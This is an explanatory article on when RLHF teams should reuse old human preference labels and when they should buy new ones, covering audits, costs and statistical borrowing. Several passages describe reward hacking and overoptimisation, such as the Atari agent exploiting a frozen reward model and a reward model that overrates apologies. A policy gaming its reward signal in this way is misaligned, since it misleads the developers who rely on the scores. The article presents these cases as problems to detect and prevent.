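# When to buy new human preference labels and when to reuse existing ones

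## Preference labels and how a dataset of them goes out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' responses. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone, because people can often tell which of two responses is better even when they could not have written either.

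Each choice a rater makes between responses is a *comparison*, or *preference label*. A team that trains one model after another accumulates comparisons, and it has to decide how much to rely on old comparisons of an earlier model's responses and how much to spend on new comparisons of the current model's. Collecting new labels takes money and weeks of work, which is a reason to reuse old ones. But the language model, its users and the standards for a good answer all change, so an old label may teach the current model something wrong or nothing at all.

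Every section uses the same invented example. A team has 100,000 comparisons of responses from an earlier model (its *old dataset*) and can pay for 10,000 new comparisons.

Statisticians have worked on related problems for decades. Adaptive clinical trials let researchers change a trial while it runs, such as by stopping it early or dropping a treatment, under rules fixed in advance. Response-adaptive randomisation changes the probability of assigning each treatment as results arrive. Researchers use optimal experimental design to choose the measurements that give the most precise estimate of an unknown quantity for a given number of observations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference training, treats buying comparisons as a design problem in which a team chooses both the pair and the rater who will judge it.

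### From a choice to a reward

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a base model, which only continues text, to answer questions. They then collect comparisons and train a *reward model* on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with its last layer changed to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Finally, they have the language model answer a large set of prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and update the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this last step is called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that produces actions. Here the actions are responses. Raters never see most of the responses used to update the policy, and the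 reward model's scores replace their judgement.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects choices to scores. If the reward model gives response A the score *a* and response B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or 73 per cent, that the rater chooses A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because the formula uses only the gap. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training widens the gap a little in the first case and narrows it in the second, with a push nearly three times as strong.

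Because only the gap between the two responses' scores counts, a comparison doesn't show whether either response is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both can be wrong. Some teams use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the policy's own probabilities. Their comparisons go out of date in the same ways.

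### What happens as the policy moves

An *on-policy label* compares responses from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" strictly, for data from the exact version they are about to update. People who collect preference data use it more loosely, and Lambert accepts data from the current family of models. A *round* is one cycle of gathering labels, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy. Labels that are on-policy when a round begins become less so with every update to the policy.

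The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is its *KL divergence* from a reference model, typically the policy before training. This is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. One simple way to move a policy is best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Its divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

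Moving the policy further does not always help, because the reward model only approximates the raters' taste. A policy that trains against it for long enough finds responses that score well and read badly. *Overoptimisation* is training during which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with human raters would take too many labels to be practical, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs and optimised policies against these models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then declined.

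For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which error reduces it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and at 25 nats the policy is no better than when it started. More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method does not apply to the other.

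They did not find a clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under their rule, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. If data are the limiting factor, adding 10,000 comparisons of the same sort to the example team's 100,000 raises the predicted gain by about 0.4 per cent. The rule assumes a fixed reference model and pairs chosen without knowledge of which responses are good, so it does not estimate the value of labels for a new model's responses or of carefully chosen pairs. Still, it gives the team little reason to buy more comparisons like those it already has.

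A gold reward model applies the same standard throughout an experiment, so studies that use one can measure the effects of changes in the responses but not of changes in the people who judge them.

### Four ways for a dataset to go stale

*Staleness* is any mismatch between an old dataset and present needs. The mismatch can be in the responses, the prompts, the raters and their instructions, or the difficulty of the pairs, and fixing one may not help with the others.

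The overoptimisation experiments capture the case where the responses change. After some training, or after a switch to a new base model, the policy writes answers unlike those in the old dataset, and the reward model has to score kinds of text it never trained on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a problem of shifting distributions and reproduces an example from Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose during training while the actual game score plummeted. Feedback gathered during training would have let people correct the loopholes as the agent found them. In the terms used for language models, the frozen data lacked *coverage*, meaning that its examples did not represent how a good policy, or a cheating one, would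 behave. The example team might have 100,000 comparisons between short answers and now be training a model that writes long ones. Reweighting can make the longest old answers count for more, but it cannot add answers that the dataset lacks, so the team has to sample new responses and have raters compare them.

Prompts change when users bring new tasks, or when a product moves into a new field or language. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a number *p* between 0 and 1 roughly measures how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. In their upper bound, *p* appears only as a multiplier of *M*, so halving the overlap between old and new prompts has the same effect on the bound as discarding half the comparisons. But matching the prompts does not guarantee a good dataset. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion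 parameters on several public preference datasets and tested them for helpfulness on prompts from Anthropic's 2022 collection. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons did worse than models trained on HelpSteer3, a 2025 NVIDIA dataset with different prompts.

Raters and their instructions change too. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how the companies' models should behave, and Lambert notes that both companies keep revising these documents. A label that was correct under last year's rules on medical advice may be wrong under this year's. Even under the same instructions, a new group of raters will judge some pairs differently. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs per task under the same instructions, and they agreed on 80 per cent of the helpfulness pairs but only 60 per cent of the summary pairs.

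Relabelling means showing an old pair to a current rater under current instructions. It fixes only this mismatch, where the old text can stay because only the label is out of date. If the model's responses have changed, relabelling produces new labels for answers the model no longer writes, so the team needs new responses instead. Adding new responses doesn't correct the old labels, however. If the example team's instructions have changed and it adds 10,000 on-policy labels to the 100,000 old ones, labels made under the old instructions still outnumber those made under the new ones by ten to one in training.

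The last form of staleness affects pairs whose labels are still correct. As the reward model and the policy improve, old pairs become too easy or too poor to add much information. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the information in a comparison as *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice. This is 0.25 at even odds and below 0.02 at a score gap of 4, where the model already predicts the choice with 98 per cent confidence. A rater's time therefore yields about fourteen times as much information on an even pair. A pair can also be uninformative because both answers are far worse than anything the current policy writes, since knowing which of two bad answers is less bad is little help in choosing between two good ones. Keeping such pairs does less harm than keeping labels made under a superseded rule, but they inflate the count of 100,000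 and make the dataset look more informative than it is.

Real datasets often have several of these problems at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to isolate. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers its labels from Reddit scores, and the models Banerjee and colleagues trained on it did worse than their untrained baseline in every model family. The responses were forum comments, not assistant answers, and the votes rewarded humour and visibility as well as help. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not bring the models up to the baseline, so the researchers suspect the votes more than the subject matter.

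### What a label costs, and what a round costs

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and over $10 for some prompts, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per human label for labour alone, based on older wages. They divided the $60,000 or more that Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers for a 2022 red-teaming project by the number of samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 trained annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each.

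| Source of the estimate | Per label | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, human | $1 to over $10 | $10,000 to over $100,000 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| Banerjee and colleagues, human | $1.30–$1.55 | $13,000–$15,500 | $130,000–$155,000 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human | $0.10–$0.70 | $1,000–$7,000 | $10,000–$70,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, AI (includes writing the responses) | $0.01–$0.02 | $100–$200 | $1,000–$2,000 |

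Human label prices vary enough to change the decision. The example team could afford to relabel all its data at the lowest price, but buying its 10,000 labels would be a major expense at the highest. Time may limit the team sooner than money. The Skywork annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 10,000 labels take about a month and 100,000 take most of a year, by which time the policy will probably have changed again.

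Some of the time and money spent on a round also does not depend on the number of labels. According to Lambert, the team must find a vendor, negotiate a contract and agree on detailed written instructions, and it must book raters weeks ahead for subjects in demand, such as mathematics and coding. A typical contract then delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The early weeks are mostly for calibration, and the team should expect to discard a larger share of those batches. Such a contract costs about $500,000, which is considered small. If the training pipeline is not ready when the data arrive, they can go out of date before anyone uses them. Fixed costs and wasted labels raise the price of each usable label. If a team spends $20,000 on fixed costs (an invented figure), buys 10,000 labels at $5 each and discards a fifth of them, it pays $8.75 per usable label.

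### How much human preference data developers still use

AI labels are a hundredth of the price of human ones, but whether they can replace them depends on the stage of training. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, model-written text has largely replaced human writing in the first step, where a model learns to answer questions. Preference data still come from both sources, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, use both. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform comparably, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but share the judging model's biases. He advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels later.

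Some tasks don't need preference labels, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against its tests. Much of the recent growth in this kind of training has come from such automatically checkable rewards. They largely avoid the problem of changed responses, because the checker can grade, at almost no cost, whatever the new policy writes. Rubrics, lists of written criteria that an AI judge applies to each response, extend the idea to tasks without a single right answer. Human comparisons matter most where no such check exists.

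Banerjee and colleagues ran the most direct test of what the money buys, comparing human and AI-generated data of equal cost. At every shared budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI data did as well or better. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. At their price, that budget buys the example team's 10,000 labels. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Mixing the two sources within a $13,000 budget generally did worse than using the better source alone. However, the comparison may overstate the AI data's advantage. An AI judge decided which model had won, and the two kinds of data differed in their responses as well as their labels. A recent assistant model wrote the AI-labelled responses, while the human summarisation labels date from 2020. Part of the gap could therefore come from the age of the human data rather than from who did the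 labelling.

Outside researchers can rarely settle such questions with better data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. Public research on reuse therefore relies heavily on gold reward models, AI judges and a few widely used datasets. The companies with the most experience of buying labels repeatedly keep most of their records private.

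## Checking whether an old dataset still fits the current model

The example team should use the first part of its 10,000 labels for a *random audit set*, a set of new comparisons kept out of training. The team draws prompts at random from recent use, and the current policy writes two responses to each. Current raters, working under current instructions, choose the better response. The team then counts how often the old reward model, trained on the 100,000 old comparisons, gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. The sample has to be random because auditing only prompts that drew complaints would make the old data look worse than they are in ordinary use.

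The baseline is the same reward model's accuracy on old comparisons that it never trained on. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of labels for testing when it built its chat models. A team that held out nothing can set aside 10,000 old comparisons and retrain the reward model on the rest.

Audit labels can go into training later. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gathered validation comparisons at a constant rate during training, then added them to the reward model's training set, since each had served only to evaluate the policy when it was collected. A team that does this needs fresh audit labels to test the retrained reward model.

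### Telling changed responses from changed raters

A fall in accuracy between the old comparisons and the new ones could come from the text or from the people judging it. To find out which, the team also has today's raters relabel a random sample of the held-out old pairs, without showing them the old labels. The old reward model now has three accuracies:

- *A*, on old pairs with their old labels
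- *B*, on old pairs with new labels
- *C*, on new pairs with new labels

The total fall, *A* − *C*, is the sum of *A* − *B* and *B* − *C*. *A* and *B* differ only in their labels, so *A* − *B* measures the effect of the change in raters and instructions. *B* and *C* differ only in their pairs, so *B* − *C* measures the effect of the change in prompts and responses. If the accuracies are 72, 71 and 67 per cent, the changed pairs account for four of the five points. If they are 72, 67 and 67 per cent, the change in raters and instructions accounts for all five.

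*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) develops a general version of this split. One model in the paper, which predicted whether people had jobs, was right 70 per cent of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, but only 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or similar people might have different chances of having a job there. The method could separate these two causes only for kinds of people common in both states. The example team has an advantage because it can show old pairs to new raters, but it can't show new responses to the raters of two years ago. If the new instructions changed only the rules for long answers, and the old dataset has no long answers, the test will wrongly attribute the change to the pairs.

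The team can divide *B* − *C* further, into response shift and prompt shift, by having the current policy answer some of the old prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses these terms and tests the two shifts separately. The distinction mattered in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), where the reward model predicted much larger gains during training than crowdworkers' choices confirmed. A significant part of the gap came from differences between the prompts used to score the policy and the conversations crowdworkers had with it.

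Relabelling also picks up ordinary disagreement between raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters agreed with each other on 72 per cent of training comparisons, so new labels that contradict 28 per cent of the old ones would be normal for such a task. The team should have two current raters judge some of the old pairs. If these raters agree with each other much more often than with the old labels, either standards have changed or the old labels were careless. To catch gradual drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. The raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

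### Harder pairs and overconfident scores

Accuracy can also fall because the new pairs are harder to judge. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from three successively better sets of policies, and its accuracy on held-out pairs from each set was 74, 70 and 67 per cent. The model had trained on all three kinds of pairs, and the researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, the larger reward model matched raters on about 70 per cent of pairs from a model trained without human feedback, but on 62 per cent of pairs from the model trained with it. Agreement between raters also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent, although the second figure has a margin of about six points.

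Rater agreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. If two interchangeable raters agree on a share *R* of pairs, the best possible model agrees with a single rater on a share between *R* and (1 + √(2*R* − 1))/2. At 60 per cent agreement, this limit is between 60 and 72 per cent, so a model at 62 per cent could be near its limit or ten points below it. The team can check whether the limit has moved by having two raters label each pair in part of the audit set.

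A second check is calibration. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, when it predicts an 80 per cent chance that raters will prefer a response, they choose that response about 80 per cent of the time. The team groups the audit pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often raters chose the favoured response. A sound model becomes less confident on hard pairs as its accuracy falls, so a model that stays just as confident is failing.

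High-scoring responses need a separate check because training pushes the policy towards them. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on helpfulness data were well calibrated overall but less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. Such pairs are harder, rarer in the training data and closer in score. The models also made some confident mistakes. For example, they strongly preferred a polished explanation of American presidential elections that contained subtle errors to an answer that admitted ignorance.

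Good audit accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. The audit can reveal faults in the old data more reliably than it can rule them out.

### How many labels the audit needs

Suppose the old reward model is right on 72 per cent of held-out old pairs and the team would want to know if accuracy on new pairs had fallen to 67 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a fall of that size. The number of labels is

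*n* = (1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ is 0.72 and *p*₁ is 0.67. The two terms in the numerator add up to about 1.28. Squaring that and dividing by 0.05² gives about 650 labels. The formula treats the 72 per cent as known exactly. With 10,000 held-out old comparisons the requirement rises only to about 700, but if the team has no more old comparisons than new ones, it needs about 1,330 of each.

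Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of labels:

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 62% | 170 |
| 67% | 650 |
| 69% | 1,800 |
| 70% | 4,000 |
| 71% | 15,900 |

The example team could not reliably detect a one-point fall even with its whole budget. A five-point fall is a reasonable target. Relabelling 650 old pairs as well brings the total to 1,300 labels, or 13 per cent of the budget. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $0.25 per pair, estimating that each pair took no more than a minute. At that rate, the two samples would cost $325 and take about 22 hours to rate. At $10 per label, they would cost $13,000.

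With 650 labels in each sample, the margin of error on *B* − *C* is about five points either way, so the team can recognise a dominant cause but can't divide a small fall between changed raters and changed pairs. This margin assumes that the labels are independent. If 13 raters each judge 50 pairs and each rater's habits make their results even slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.02), the team needs almost twice as many labels for the same margin.

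Averages can hide a failure in one group of prompts. If safety prompts make up 2 per cent of use, a random sample of 650 contains about 13 of them. Detecting a five-point fall among them would take 650 safety comparisons, which would mean labelling about 32,500 random pairs. The team should instead sample extra prompts at random from within the safety group, then weight the group by its true 2 per cent share when calculating overall accuracy. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. With five independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Testing each group at the 1 per cent level lowers that to about 5 per cent but raises the number of labels needed per group from 650 to about 960. Repeating one test as labels arrive also makes a false alarm more likely. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a way to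 narrow the search, which first tests whether either kind of shift has badly hurt any subgroup and looks for the variables responsible only if one has.

### Warning signs that need no new labels

A team can calculate several warning signs during training without paying raters. These signs help the team decide when to audit, but they can't reveal a change in raters because they include no new human judgements.

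KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether its responses have become worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model with three possible responses. Two are common and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has an acceptability of 0.4 and appears 2 per cent of the time, but the reward model overrates it. If training raises the third response's share to half and divides the rest equally between the other two, average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.58, yet the KL divergence is only 1.3 nats, less than that of best-of-16 sampling. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that severe overoptimisation routinely occurs under strict KL limits. A large divergence can also be harmless, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more divergence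 than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

Disagreement between reward models is a more direct check. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model scored the policy lower than the other did. Both halves came from the same raters and policies, so the models may share mistakes, and their agreement is weak evidence that the policy is sound.

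Meta has used a related warning sign in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model. In version 12, the reward model scored the new model's responses higher than the old one's on 70.7 per cent of prompts from users but only 43.7 per cent of prompts from internal testing. Successful versions had usually had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent on user prompts. In a live test, version 12 barely changed how many users engaged and reduced the depth of their engagement by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a warning. The 65 per cent limit is based largely on one failed version and on engagement, so other teams should set their own.

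Importance weights compare how likely the new and old policies are to write the responses in the old dataset. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines a pair's weight as the new policy's probability of writing both responses divided by the old policy's. When a few weights dominate, few old comparisons resemble current output. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is the number of evenly weighted pairs the dataset is equivalent to. If 1,000 of the 100,000 old pairs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 3,900.

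The effective sample size can understate how well the old data fits, because small changes multiply over a long response. If the new policy is just 1 per cent more likely to write each token of two 300-token responses, the pair's weight is almost 400, though a reader might notice no difference. The effective sample size can also overstate the fit. If the policy now writes something absent from the old data, the old pairs may all have similarly tiny weights, which keeps the effective sample size high. The average weight should be near 1, so an average far below that suggests the old data lacks responses the policy now writes.

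Average scores can also hide differences between reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the whole distribution of a reward model's scores with that of a gold reward model. Every 300 training steps, they used both models to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions, then rescaled each set of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the average similarity of scores within each set minus their similarity across sets, and is near zero when the distributions match. The models' mean scores converged over successive rounds, but within each round the discrepancy fell at first and rose again at high KL divergence. The mean scores did not reveal this mismatch, which was probably among the highest scores, where optimisation does the most damage. A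 team with human raters has no gold scores, but it can use the same measure to compare two of its own reward models. The measure ignores which response received which score, so two models could rank responses in opposite orders and still appear to match.

Some newer detectors use the models' internal activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's internal activations differed clearly between eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, but a team needs known failures before it can recognise such a pattern. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to search for its own failures, which could supply examples for raters to check. Evaluation outside the training loop remains the more direct test. In simulations for *EvalStop* (2026), a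 rule based on such evaluation wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of healthy training runs, while a rule based on a fixed level of progress stopped about 65 per cent of them.

### Acting on the audit

| Audit outcome | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration hold on new pairs, including high-scoring ones | The old data still fit | Keep the old data and repeat the audit after the next large model change |
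| Accuracy holds on relabelled old pairs but falls on new pairs | Changed responses or prompts | Test the current policy on old prompts to see which, then buy comparisons of current responses |
| Accuracy falls equally on relabelled old pairs and new pairs | Changed raters or instructions | Find the affected topics and relabel or remove those old pairs |
| Accuracy falls on relabelled old pairs and falls further on new pairs | Both | Correct the old labels before adding new comparisons |
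| Accuracy, rater agreement and the model's confidence all fall together | Harder pairs | Keep the old data and have several raters judge each close pair |
| Overall accuracy holds, but the model is overconfident on high-scoring pairs | Too few good responses in the old data | Limit policy training and buy comparisons of high-scoring responses |
| Overall accuracy holds but falls in one group of prompts | A local gap or a changed rule | Relabel old pairs from that group, then buy new ones if the labels still hold |
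| No clear fall, but the margin of error includes one that would matter | Too few audit labels | Enlarge the audit before relying on the old data |

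## How many new labels an old dataset is worth

Once an audit has found a mismatch, the team can express the remaining value of the old comparisons in *equivalent new labels*, the number of new labels that would give the same accuracy. For a single quantity, such as a win rate, the team can calculate this number from the old dataset's size and bias.

### The value of biased labels

Suppose the example team wants to know how often current raters prefer the longer of two responses. Each label is a yes or a no, so if the true rate is *p*, the variance of one label is *s*² = *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and 0.2475 when *p* is 55 per cent.

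With *k* new labels, the mean squared error of the estimated rate is *s*²/*k*. The *n* old labels have a random error of *s*²/*n* and also a bias *b*, the gap between the rate in the old dataset and today's rate. More old labels reduce the random error but not the bias, so the old estimate has a mean squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Setting the two errors equal and solving for *k* gives

*k* = 1 / (1/*n* + *b*²/*s*²)

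If the old labels are unbiased, *k* equals *n*, but any bias keeps *k* below *s*²/*b*², however large the old dataset is. If raters chose the longer response 55 per cent of the time in the old data and 50 per cent now, the bias is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.25/0.05², or 100. The team's 100,000 old labels are then worth about 100 new ones, and the first 100 of them would have been worth 50 new ones. With a bias of one percentage point, the ceiling is 2,500 and the old dataset is worth about 2,400 new labels.

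The team will usually combine the old rate with a rate from *m* new labels. If the old rate gets a weight of *w* and the new rate gets 1 − *w*, the mean squared error is *w*²*s*²/*k* + (1 − *w*)²*s*²/*m*. This is smallest when *w* = *k*/(*k* + *m*), where it equals *s*²/(*k* + *m*). At that weight, the old data are worth exactly *k* new labels. Merging the datasets and counting every label equally gives the old rate a weight of *n*/(*n* + *m*), or 91 per cent for the example team. The table shows the results for 100,000 old and 10,000 new labels, in equivalent new labels.

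| Bias | Old data alone | Best weight on the old rate | Both, at the best weight | Both, counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 91% | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 points | 71,400 | 88% | 81,400 | 80,700 |
| 0.5 points | 9,100 | 48% | 19,100 | 10,900 |
| 1 point | 2,400 | 20% | 12,400 | 2,900 |
| 2 points | 620 | 6% | 10,600 | 750 |
| 5 points | 100 | 1% | 10,100 | 120 |

The old dataset is worth as much as the whole budget of new labels only if its bias is below about half a percentage point. Counting each old label the same as a new one is a bad default here. If the bias is five points, a team that buys 10,000 new labels and pools them this way gets a result only as accurate as 120 new labels would give on their own.

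### Which past data clinical trials accept

Medical researchers face the same problem when they have too few control patients, who receive the standard treatment for comparison. They could fill the gap with controls from earlier trials. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for using these earlier controls. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) applies the same conditions to patients from hospital records. Each condition has a counterpart for preference labels.

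| Pocock's condition for past controls | Counterpart for old comparisons |
|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined treatment | The same model wrote the responses |
| They were in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | The prompts are recent and the team selected them by the same rules |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | Raters followed the same instructions |
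| Important patient characteristics had similar distributions | Topics, languages and difficulty had similar shares |
| The same organisation ran the study with largely the same investigators | The same vendor supplied largely the same raters |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | Nothing else has changed, such as the rating screen |

The example team's old data fail the first condition because an earlier model wrote the responses. Past medical data rarely meet all six conditions exactly either, as Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues note in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (2020). They replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how large each difference is and whether an analyst can adjust for it. They would merge old and new data without adjustment only when both come from essentially the same study.

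Pan (2026) argues in *Qualify-Then-Borrow* that researchers should make these checks before they compare outcomes, because similar outcomes can hide a mismatch. If the old raters preferred longer responses but judged a model whose long answers were poor, they might choose the longer response as often as today's raters do. The differences in raters and models would cancel in the average but not on individual prompts.

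Pan sorts past data into three groups: usable as is, repairable, and unusable. A source with too many high-risk patients is repairable if it includes each patient's risk, because researchers can compare patients within each risk group and then weight the groups by their shares in the new trial. Some records of cell therapy begin when patients receive the infusion, so they omit people who became too ill to receive it while they waited. If nobody kept the earlier records, weighting can't restore those patients. Similarly, the example team can correct for too many coding prompts in its old data, but not for a complete lack of long answers.

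Pan tested the approach in 82 simulated scenarios, each run 10,000 times, for a trial with 50 treated patients and 25 controls. In one scenario, two past sources had the same distribution of outcomes, but one had misclassified them. One method compared outcomes to decide how much to discount each source, and it borrowed about equally from both. When it used the faulty source, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 91.8 per cent of the time, and its estimates were off by 4.8 percentage points on average. With full merging, the intervals contained the true value only 60.8 per cent of the time. In another scenario, the past source had a different mix of patients, and correcting for this before borrowing cut the bias from 1.94 to 0.80 points.

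### Power priors and dynamic borrowing

Most methods for discounting past data are Bayesian. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the new data arrive, and update it with those data. A *power prior* builds this distribution from the old data, with their likelihood raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For a win rate, each old label then counts as a fraction *a* of a label, and *n* old observations contribute an effective sample size of *a* × *n* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2021, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*).

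The formula above gives *k*/*n* as the best value of *a*, which for the example team's data is 0.024 with a one-point bias and 0.001 with a five-point bias. But the analyst has to choose *a* before seeing the new results, and Bennett and colleagues list the difficulty of doing so as a disadvantage of the method.

*Dynamic borrowing* uses the new data to determine how much to discount the old data. One version of the power prior treats *a* as unknown and estimates it from how well the old and new data agree. A *commensurate prior* centres the prior for the new rate on the old rate and estimates how far apart the two are likely to be. A *robust mixture prior* combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one that allows almost any rate. The analyst chooses the starting weights, and the new data shift weight towards the prior that predicted them better.

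The current US regulatory text on these methods is a draft from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). In it, the FDA asks companies to choose a borrowing method in advance, justify the relevance and recency of the past data, and simulate what would happen if the past and new results conflicted. The draft also describes completed cases. The main analysis of the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, borrowed from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses of their use in children borrowed from adult data. The FDA's reviewers considered this justified because the disease is similar in children and adults.

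The FDA draft also explains that large old datasets need discounting because results from adults could otherwise meet the usual standard of proof before a trial in children had begun, and would often overwhelm that trial's findings. A team with ten old labels for every new one is in a similar position. The draft recommends reporting a prior's influence as an effective sample size. This measures how much weight the analysis gives the old data, whereas *k* is the number of new labels the old data are worth given their true bias. An analyst can set *a* to 0.5 and give the old data the weight of 50,000 labels when they are worth 100.

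### Controls from earlier in the same trial

A *platform trial* tests several treatments against a shared control group, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. If a treatment joins in the third year, the control patients from the first two years are its *non-concurrent controls*. They followed the same protocol, so they meet more of Pocock's conditions than patients from an unrelated trial would, but medical care and the kinds of patients enrolling may have changed since. The FDA draft cites two cancer trials, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise, whose researchers proposed combining such controls with a model of how outcomes shift over time. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that time trends also bias trials that change the share of patients assigned to each treatment as results arrive.

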